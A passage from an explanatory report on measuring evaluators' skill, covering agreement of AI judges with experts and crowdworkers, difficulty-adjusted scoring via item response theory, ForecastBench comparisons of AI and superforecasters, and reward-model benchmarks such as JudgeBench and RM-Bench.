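The judge agrees moderately well with the experts and hardly at all with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so the judge's low agreement with them wasn't because it was too weak. Narayanan also tried six model sizes, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

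Combining the two groups would hide the problem. If we weighted their average ratings equally, the judge's correlation with the combined rating would be about 0.41, which looks like mediocre agreement with everybody. Correcting for noise wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both groups' average ratings are reliable.

The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have rated different things. Sixteen computer systems wrote the summaries. Differences between the systems explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article was being summarized.

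The experts are clearly more useful to someone who wants to know which system writes better summaries, but that doesn't prove their ratings correct. They rated in two rounds and saw one another's first scores before the second, which may explain some of their agreement. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups aren't interchangeable, and the study covers a single dataset.

Choosing raters is harder for toxicity, where a website may care how ordinary readers react. Gordon and colleagues cite research in which feminist activists, antiracism activists and amateurs labelled hate speech differently. None of these groups is an obvious authority for the other two. If the aim is to protect readers, the raters should resemble the readers, including any group the comments tend to target. If the aim is to apply a written policy, people trained in it are a better choice. An agreement figure means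 little unless the developer says who the raters were.

### Giving disputed items less weight

He and colleagues designed Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA) for people who need a single score for an AI judge. It gives disputed items less weight and compares the judge with individual raters instead of a pooled label. For each item, it uses three average distances:

- H is the distance between one person's rating and another's.
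- J is the distance between the judge's rating and people's ratings.
- R is the distance we would expect between people's ratings and those of a random scorer, who ignores the item but uses each rating as often as people do overall.

An item's weight, w, is R − H, or zero if that is negative. The score is

HCA = Σw(R − J) / Σw(R − H).

Random scoring gets 0, and a judge that is as close to people as they are to one another gets 1. He and colleagues give an example with three items, assuming that people use the ratings 1 to 5 equally often overall:

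| People's ratings | H | R | Weight | Judge's rating | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | Any | Not used |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67) = 0.60.

The third item shows why the weighting makes sense. People's ratings of it are further from one another than from a random scorer's, so a judge's closeness to those ratings is almost no evidence of its skill. Keeping only the unanimous items would also remove the noise, but it can waste a lot of data. For one of the commit-message criteria, people were unanimous on only 8.5% of items.

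The argument against the weighting is that contested cases barely affect the score. On the other commit-message criterion, how well a message explains the reason for a change, disputed messages are 50% of the items but have 17% of the weight. Their influence is even smaller than that, because the formula multiplies each weight by a gap that also shrinks as people disagree more. A judge that matched people on the undisputed half of the messages and scored the disputed half at random would probably have an HCA above 0.9. Gordon and colleagues similarly object to dropping disputed items from a dataset, because dropping them hides opinions that users hold and cases that the classifier will still have to decide.

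HCA is therefore reasonable for choosing a judge for routine work, but not for choosing one to settle disputes. Scores above 1 also need careful interpretation. On a set of 124 pieces of code rated for readability, a judge made up of several cooperating AI agents scored 1.13, meaning its ratings were closer to people's than people's were to one another. A judge can achieve this by staying near the middle of the range. People disagreed so much about readability that random scores matched their ratings almost as closely as they matched one another's.

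### Discrimination and inconsistency

Some measures need no reference answer at all. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that people usually need experts precisely where no correct answers are available for checking them. It recommends the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio, named after a statistician and two psychologists. The idea is that a good evaluator gives different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to the same case on different occasions:

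ratio = discrimination / inconsistency.

Discrimination here is the variance between an evaluator's average ratings for different cases, multiplied by the number of times they rated each case. Inconsistency is the average variance between repeat ratings of the same case. Suppose four teachers each mark three essays twice, and essay C is the best and A the worst:

| | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
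|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady teacher | 60, 64 | 70, 74 | 80, 84 | 200 | 8 | 25 |
| Erratic teacher | 52, 72 | 62, 82 | 72, 92 | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| Indifferent teacher | 70, 71 | 70, 71 | 70, 71 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Backwards teacher | 80, 84 | 70, 74 | 60, 64 | 200 | 8 | 25 |

The ratio correctly separates the steady teacher from the erratic and indifferent ones. Measuring consistency alone would have put the indifferent teacher first. But the backwards teacher ties with the steady one, because the ratio doesn't depend on which essays are better. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently about something unrelated to performance. A teacher who marked essays by length could also get an excellent ratio.

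The evidence for the ratio is mixed. When twelve experienced golfers putted towards targets, their rankings by the ratio and by accuracy correlated fairly well, at 0.68. For twenty students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The ratio didn't differ significantly between the three groups, and it was unrelated to flight experience. Experience isn't the same as skill, but a useful measure of skill should probably show a difference between pilots and geography students on this task.

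Rewarding consistency is also questionable when the case is ambiguous. Gordon and colleagues note that a fact-checker may reread an article and change the verdict because a different part stands out. The ratio would count the change as a fault, even though both verdicts are defensible.

### AI judges that repeat themselves

AI judges are easy to test for consistency, because they don't remember their earlier answers unless someone supplies them. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three models three times each on the same items. One task was to decide whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well each model agreed with itself, and the other columns give balanced accuracy against human labels:

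| | Alpha between runs | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The more consistent models were also more accurate, so very low consistency is a useful warning of inaccuracy. But consistency didn't cause the accuracy. Switching off the randomness in how a model chooses its words should make it give the same verdict every time, yet doing so made all three models very slightly less accurate. On MT-Bench, where judges compare two conversations, alpha was only 0.27 to 0.56.

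Other judges are almost perfectly consistent but still wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had the small model LLaMA-3-8B give each of 300 answers a mark out of 100, three times. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same mark all three times, but its marks had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average human mark and were about 23 points too high. Ambiguity can't explain these errors, because the nine human raters agreed very closely.

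Averaging repeated ratings removes random error but leaves a shared bias untouched. If a judge's ratings of an essay average b points too high and vary around that average with variance v, the mean of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + v/n.

With a bias of 10 points and a standard deviation of 5, the expected squared error is 125 for one rating and 102.5 for the mean of ten, and averaging more ratings cannot bring it below 100.

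*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes this problem in essay marking. Nine of twelve AI judges met the usual standard of consistency with one rating per essay, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of essays, even the best judge's errors were larger than the typical difference between two trained human markers. The judges' biases also differed, so replacing one judge with another could change a student's mark.

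Some reliability figures reflect the responses being marked much more than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) applies a standard coefficient of internal consistency to verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and gets 0.522. Error-free verdicts on the same responses give 0.523, so a developer who took 0.522 as evidence of an unreliable judge would be misreading it.

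Checking consistency first still makes sense, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends, because a judge whose ratings are mostly noise can't match anyone's opinion well. The next check is whether the judge responds to the right things. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to the material being judged, only some of which should have affected the verdict. Judges that scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits scored only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

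This test would catch a teacher who marks essays by length, which the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio can't do. People still have to decide which edits matter, but that is often easier than agreeing on a mark. Two teachers who would give an essay 60 and 75 may both expect it to lose marks if someone deletes its main argument.

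## Adjusting scores for difficulty

Scoring only the contested cases throws away most of an evaluator's record. The alternative is to keep every case and estimate its difficulty, as UmpScorecards does when it works out the accuracy expected of an average umpire. Exam designers have a general method for this, called item response theory, because students who sit different papers need comparable marks. It estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together.

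### The most informative cases

The two-parameter version of the model gives the chance that an evaluator gets a case right:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the evaluator's ability and b is the difficulty of the case, on the same scale. When the two are equal, P is 50%. The parameter a, which exam designers call the case's discrimination, is how steeply P rises with ability. If a is close to zero, strong and weak evaluators do about equally well on the case, so the result is weak evidence of anyone's skill.

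Each case adds a²P(1 − P) of information about the evaluator's ability. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. In the table, a is 1. The last two columns are for yes-or-no verdicts, where even a guesser is right half the time, so P can't fall below 50%.

| Case, relative to the evaluator's ability | Chance of being right | Information | Chance of being right (yes-or-no) | Information (yes-or-no) |
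|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units too easy | 95% | 0.045 | 98% | 0.022 |
| 1 unit too easy | 73% | 0.197 | 87% | 0.083 |
| Matched | 50% | 0.250 | 75% | 0.083 |
| 1 unit too hard | 27% | 0.197 | 63% | 0.042 |
| 3 units too hard | 5% | 0.045 | 52% | 0.002 |

With 100 cases whose difficulty matches the skill being measured, the standard error of the skill estimate is 0.2. It would take about 550 cases that are three units too hard to get the same standard error. The hardest cases are not the most informative, because nearly everybody misses them.

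Guessing makes very hard cases even less useful. On yes-or-no verdicts, a case three units too easy for the evaluator carries about ten times as much information as one three units too hard, because a right answer on the hard case was probably lucky, while a wrong answer on the easy case shows a real weakness. Yes-or-no cases are most informative when the evaluator gets them right about 81% of the time.

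The best cases for a test also depend on who is taking it. Scans that show which average radiologists are more skilled may be too easy to show which of two excellent ones is better.

### The cost of a small test

Suppose an evaluator gets 75 of 100 contested cases right. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 4.3 percentage points, so the evaluator's true accuracy could plausibly be from 67% to 83%. Halving the standard error would take 400 cases. If two evaluators each judge a different set of 100 cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about six points.

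A difficulty model reduces this problem by also using the easier cases, but only if the same ability matters for easy and contested cases. In the earlier example, evaluator A was slightly better than B on easy cases but much worse on contested ones. A single θ for each evaluator can't describe this pattern, because in the model whoever has the higher ability θ does better on every case. The model would therefore treat A's and B's different strengths as noise. Comparing accuracy by stratum is worthwhile before trusting one ability estimate.

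### Forecasters who choose their questions

Item response theory was first developed for answers that are either right or wrong. Two groups of researchers extended it to probability forecasts, using data from the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence tournament. Participants chose which questions to answer, so they could improve their average Brier score by picking easy ones.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, rounded each forecast to one of six values from 0 to 1. Each value leads to a Brier score s between 0 and 1. Leaving aside a constant for each possible score, their model makes the chance of getting score s proportional to

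exp[a(1 − s)(θ − b)].

The ability estimate then depends on the forecaster's Brier scores, with each question weighted by its a.

They fitted the model to 241 forecasters and 157 questions, and a ranged from 0.04 to 10.43. The model fitted 22 questions poorly, and their average a was 0.3. These 22 included 13 of the 32 questions on which the status quo changed and 7 of the 120 on which it held. Nearly everyone got a bad Brier score on some questions with surprising outcomes, and those scores didn't distinguish better forecasters from worse ones. A test built from the questions with the worst average scores would contain many such questions.

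Each year the project named the 2% of forecasters with the best Brier scores "superforecasters". In Bo and colleagues' data, superforecasters were ahead of the others by 2.09 standard deviations in estimated ability and 1.55 in Brier score. That comparison is partly circular, because Brier scores from the same tournament were used to choose the superforecasters.

Predicting later performance is a better test. For the 130 forecasters who continued into a fourth year, past Brier scores explained 37% of the variation in new ones, the ability estimates explained 39%, and the two together explained 41%. The gain is small, but these forecasters had answered nearly all the same questions, so the model had little difference in difficulty to correct for.

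In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues also adjusted for how far ahead each forecast was made, since an event is usually easier to forecast a week ahead than three months ahead. They estimated each person's ability from ten forecasts, then again from 66 others. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.48 for ordinary Brier scores and 0.59 for Brier scores standardised question by question.

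Although this model measures ability consistently, its estimates explained only 7% of the variation in Brier scores when Bo and colleagues tried it on the fourth-year data. This is probably because it penalises confident mistakes only lightly. It predicts that a forecaster will almost never give the actual outcome a probability below about 12%, and the person with the highest estimated ability made many extreme forecasts. Merkle and colleagues liked that it rewards boldness, but they concede that it may not penalise people enough for being extreme and wrong. A model tied to a proper score is better for anyone who will act on the probabilities.

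### Treating an AI judge as an exam question

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* applies the theory to AI judges by swapping the roles. The texts take the place of the students, so θ is the quality of a text. The judge takes the place of the exam question, and a and b describe how it rates:

P(rating of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))),

where b_k is the quality at which the judge becomes more likely than not to give at least k.

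The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 as judges of summaries, conversations, answers to users and generated images. They repeated each test after adding typos, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions. To pass, a judge's measurements had to vary by no more than 10% between versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between texts.

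No model passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, but its measurements of coherence varied by 29%. More detailed instructions generally made judges steadier. Moving from a three-point to a five-point scale made their measurements more reliable, but a seven-point scale did not consistently improve them further.

Reliable ratings again did not necessarily match people's. On images, every model had a reliability of at least 0.80, but the correlation between their ratings and people's was close to zero.

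### Relative and peer scores

A simpler way to adjust for difficulty is to compare forecasters with others who answered the same question. A peer score, such as the one used by the forecasting site Metaculus, is the difference between a forecaster's score and the average score of the others. A question on which everyone does badly therefore doesn't lower anyone's peer score by much.

Subtracting other people's scores preserves a forecaster's incentive to be honest, because the forecaster can't change those scores. But it affects which questions people choose to answer. A forecaster who wants a high peer score should answer only when the crowd seems wrong, even if an honest forecast that agreed with the crowd would be useful. Like the umpires' scores, peer scores depend on how good everyone else is.

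Standardised scores also divide the difference by the standard deviation of everyone's scores on the question. This can reward dishonesty, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. Suppose half the crowd gives an event a 2% chance and half gives it 20%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, so a non-event gets about eight times as much weight. By the earlier formula for weighted outcomes, a forecaster who believes the chance is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 1.4%.

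### How ForecastBench compares different questions

The most prominent use of difficulty adjustment for AI is in ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Every two weeks it releases 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are what FRI calls dataset questions, which a program writes from data series such as inflation rates, share prices and counts of riots. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030.

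In the first comparison with people, from July 2024, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions, and that the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. FRI's published comparisons up to the summer of 2026 still used those human forecasts, although the AI systems were by then answering different questions. Raw Brier scores would therefore favor whichever group had the easier questions.

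Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that FRI measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score, which it subtracts from the forecaster's. A forecaster who does as well as the market gets an adjusted score of zero, and one who does better gets a negative score.

Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates a separate effect for each question and each forecaster. Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 in one round and an old model scores 0.15. In a later round, the old model scores 0.18 and a new one scores 0.12. The superforecasters beat the old model by 0.05 and the new model beat it by 0.06, so the new model is 0.01 better than the superforecasters after adjustment, despite its worse raw score.

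This works only if the old model's skill stays the same. If it did worse in the later round because its knowledge was out of date, the questions would look harder than they were and the new model would get too much credit. To limit this, FRI leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. The comparison is still indirect. GPT-4.5, for instance, answered none of the questions that the superforecasters did.

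FRI also tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of ForecastBench, reports that the rank correlation with true skill was 0.91 for the adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for a peer score, 0.78 for a Brier skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Adjusting for difficulty helps when forecasters answer different questions. Unlike Bo and colleagues' model, FRI's adjustment doesn't give less weight to questions whose outcomes nobody could have predicted.

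### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI began to publish its scores on a new scale. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A forecaster with perfect foresight has an index of 100%, and one who always says 50% has an index of 50%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every one that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51%.

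Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after readers pointed out the mistake. On a single question, the index is 100% minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is the linear score and rewards exaggeration. The problem shrinks as the number of questions grows. In their simulation, with ten independent questions, the best report was already very close to the honest one. FRI converts the scores only after averaging them, so the rankings are the same as with Brier scores.

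The index changes how large a gap between Brier scores looks. A 0.01 improvement adds 1.1 points to the index when the Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but 2.4 points when it falls from 0.05 to 0.04.

It also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Before taking the square root, FRI adds the average difficulty of all market questions back to the forecaster's adjusted score. Dominus found that this average rose by 37% between April and August 2026. As a result, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score hadn't changed.

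### AI systems and superforecasters

In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically level with superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. It searches for news, combines several models' forecasts and has another model review the reasoning.

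The p-value for the difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters was 0.41, so a gap that large would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had been resolved by August, so either could still be the better forecaster.

Newer results from Metaculus don't need an adjustment, because people and AI systems answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives head-to-head scores for a team of leading bots against a team of professional forecasters, where a score of zero would be a tie.

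| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

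Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, disputes how much ForecastBench shows. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, objects that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and without the teamwork that usually improves their forecasts, and that AI developers have since learned exactly what the dataset questions look like. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the July announcement, argues that some market questions are effectively dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who worries that, with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

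The objections about the human baseline are strong, and FRI accepts part of them. It said in its July announcement that the comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and that the results are more consistent with parity between AI and humans than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

Other parts of the case have since weakened. In April Good Judgment stressed that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, but by August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. In July it cited the professionals' large lead over bots on Metaculus, but that lead had almost vanished by the summer season.

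Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Superforecasters did better in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But when the event happens, the Brier score for a 92% forecast is only 0.0064 worse than for a 100% forecast, so one such decision is very weak evidence of greater skill.

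### Copying the market

Good Judgment's most important criticism concerns the copying of market prices, which FRI itself had discovered. In 2025 GPT-4.5 led all models on market questions, including several newer ones. ForecastBench had included the market price in the model's prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about half a percentage point of the price.

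Copying market prices is a sensible way to get a good forecast, since they are usually accurate, but it shows almost nothing about the model's own judgement. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on another set of prediction markets and found that most of them, like GPT-4.5, stayed close to the prices in their prompts.

FRI runs its own basic models on the same questions with and without giving them the price, and Dominus compared the results. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

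The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and some of their written explanations mention them. Forecasters who know the market price can still show skill, but the score needs to separate the information they added from the information already in the price.

### Measuring skill beyond the consensus

On the adjusted market score, the market itself scores zero. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw, but the scores use the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084, so the market was slightly harder to beat than that description implies.

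Without the correction, the two entries that stood out were Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.022, p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (−0.017, p = 0.017). Dominus argues that neither needs the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, but FRI singled out Cassi's system because it was at the top of a long leaderboard, so it may have been selected partly by luck. Copying the latest price can't explain either lead, since that would give a score of exactly zero.

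Subtracting the market's score shows whether a forecaster beat the market, but it can't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, because everyone loses the same amount. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, makes this point and proposes a different measure. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that uses both the price and the forecast. The forecaster's contribution is

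[log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone] / N,

where the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities given to what actually happened, and N is the number of questions. Adding any forecast improves the fit a little by chance, so the preprint subtracts 1/(2N).

Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, AI models contributed about 0.001 per question, which raises the probability given to the actual outcome by a factor of about 1.001. Newer models did no better than older ones. In the 2024 round, superforecasters contributed about 0.09, a factor of 1.09. They led the models by 0.087 on the same 56 questions (95% interval 0.004 to 0.177).

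The human figure may be too high. The preprint gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on these questions, while Dominus uses the price on the due date and gives it 0.100 on almost the same set. If the preprint used the older price, part of the superforecasters' contribution could come from ten extra days of news. The AI figure comes mainly from FRI's own test models, not from specialised systems like Cassi's. Outside teams' systems contributed more, about 0.004, but that average depended heavily on a single round.

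*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found a larger contribution from an AI system by looking for the most accurate blend of its forecasts and market prices. On heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but the best blend gave it about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can still be worth consulting if it makes different mistakes.

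### Questions on which the market is unsure

A contribution beyond the consensus should be easiest to find where the consensus is weak. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten AI models with market prices and sorted the questions by how far the price was from certainty. When the price was near 50%, seven of the ten models had better Brier scores than the market. When the market was confident, it scored much better than the models. The models' errors had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the market's, so models and markets often did badly on different questions.

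Part of this pattern is arithmetic. Suppose the market price equals the true probability and a model's forecast is five percentage points off. The model's expected Brier score is then 0.0025 worse than the market's at any price. That difference is 1% of the market's expected score if the probability is 50%, but 5% if the probability is 5%. *TimeSeek* scores skill relative to the market, so the same error looks five times as bad on the easier question. *TimeSeek* also warns that its groups show where models compete best with the market, which is not quite the same as how hard the questions are.

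Dominus found a similar pattern on ForecastBench without using a ratio. Forecasters did best relative to the market on questions priced near 50%, and worst on those priced near 0% or 100%. The difference in adjusted Brier score was 0.035 across all entries and 0.013 among the 90 strongest. About half of the market questions were priced within five points of 0% or 100%. A system's overall score on market questions therefore depends heavily on whether it stays close to the market price on nearly settled questions, and much less on its judgement on uncertain ones.

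FRI could publish a separate score for questions priced between 30% and 70%. Forecasters see a price before they answer, so grouping questions by that price wouldn't give them a reason to be dishonest. But measuring skill this way would take many questions. Suppose the market price is 50% on every question, and a forecaster can tell which events really have a 60% chance and which have a 40% chance. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.24 and the market's is 0.25. On any one question the forecaster scores either 0.09 better or 0.11 worse than the market, so it would take nearly 400 questions for the average lead to reach twice its standard error.

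## What hard cases show about overseers of AI

Researchers can create difficult cases for testing overseers by taking problems with known answers and collecting wrong solutions that look right, whereas forecasters have to wait for difficult questions to resolve. Most of these tests are for AI judges and reward models. Reward models are trained to score outputs, and developers use them to train other models or to pick the best of several outputs.

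### Wrong answers that look good

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each one several times, kept those it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one, producing 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, differences in style give a judge little help.

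JudgeBench, like other tests built from one model's mistakes, is especially hard for that model. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the style of the answers. In one example, the right answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave them almost the same score, 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer answer with the same mistake. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the "hard" comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

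*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes guessing harder by setting one right answer against three wrong ones. Most of the prompts came from real users and had not been published before. A separate group of 102 prompts has several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right ones similar scores.

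### How scores fell and recovered

Scores on the new tests were much lower at first. In Tan and colleagues' original experiments, GPT-4o picked the better answer in 91% of ordinary pairs from an older test of instruction following, but in only 56.6% of JudgeBench pairs. The best reward models reached 64% on JudgeBench, although some had reached 97% on older sets of mathematics and code. The leading reward model on RM-Bench in 2024 was right 89.0% of the time when the right answer was more elaborate, but only 46.6% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborate. On RewardBench 2, leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the top score in 2025 was 84.1%.

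Part of the drop comes from stricter scoring. A judge that prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time would pick the right answer out of four only 0.9³ = 73% of the time, if its errors were independent. JudgeBench showed each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent verdicts as wrong. Tan and colleagues compared the results with a guessing rate of 50%, but a judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, so GPT-4o's 56.6% was further above chance than their comparison suggested.

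Newer models do far better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared 17 judges and reward models, including JEV, a cheap service that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. These are some of their results:

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9% | 71.7% |
| Skywork V2 8B (reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
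| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |

The seven models score within 3.4 points of each other on RewardBench but are spread across 22 points on JudgeBench. Someone choosing by RewardBench would prefer the Skywork model to GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra is far better at recognising subtle errors. These JudgeBench scores come from showing each pair in only one order, so they aren't directly comparable with Tan and colleagues' figures.

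GPT-6 Astra also largely avoids the problem with style. On a sample of RM-Bench, it was right 91.8% of the time when the two answers had the same style and 90.1% when the wrong one was more elaborate. JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6%. On 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, GPT-6 Astra scored 75% and the Skywork model 79%, but that sample is too small to rank them. Li and colleagues ran most of the reasoning models at low effort, so these models might do better at higher effort.

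Judging the work of AI agents is still difficult. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well models judge agents that operate a computer, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 89.7%. A model that is good at a task may be a relatively poor judge of it. *RankJudge* (2026), which tests judges on pairs of long conversations, ranked Claude Opus 4.7 well below GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which cases separate the judges

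Li and colleagues sorted 4,850 items by how many of 13 other AI judges got them wrong. All 13 were right on about two-thirds of the items, and on these JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 Astra 99.7%. On the 311 items that at least ten judges got wrong, both scored 9.6%. The difference between the two came from the items in between, where JEV trailed by 13 points when three to five judges were wrong and by 15 when six to nine were.

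Many of the hardest items were probably labelled wrongly. A member of the team rechecked a sample without seeing the labels or verdicts. The sample included 26 factual answers that both JEV and GPT-6 Astra had supposedly misjudged, and the evidence didn't support the original label on 24 of them. A test made only of items that nearly every judge fails would therefore contain many labelling errors.

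JEV and GPT-6 Astra differed most when the judge had to work something out. Both scored 99–100% on programs with a visible bug, but JEV scored 21 points lower than GPT-6 Astra on programming problems where the judge had to trace what the code would do. On logic puzzles, JEV scored 68.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9%.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, found a related pattern in a much larger set of pairs, many of them matters of taste. When two AI judges preferred different responses, they still agreed 86% of the time about individual qualities, such as which response was more specific, but only 64% of the time about which was more factually accurate.

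If an AI judge's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, its low-confidence cases can be sent to a stronger judge. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 90%, it was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra (94.7% against 94.4%). On the rest, it was less accurate (67.7% against 75.0%). Li and colleagues then tested a system that accepts JEV's confident verdicts and sends the other cases to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 new pairs, the system was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost. The saving shrinks as cases get harder. On two new sets of difficult pairs, the system had to send 74% of them to GPT-6 Astra to match its accuracy.

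### How an accurate judge can misrank models

A judge can be right most of the time and still rank models in the wrong order if its errors depend on which model it is judging. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, demonstrate this on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The judge answers each question itself and marks a model's answer correct if it matches its own. As the judge, GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly but badly misranked a group made up of itself, Claude Sonnet and two invented models, made by correcting some of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers.

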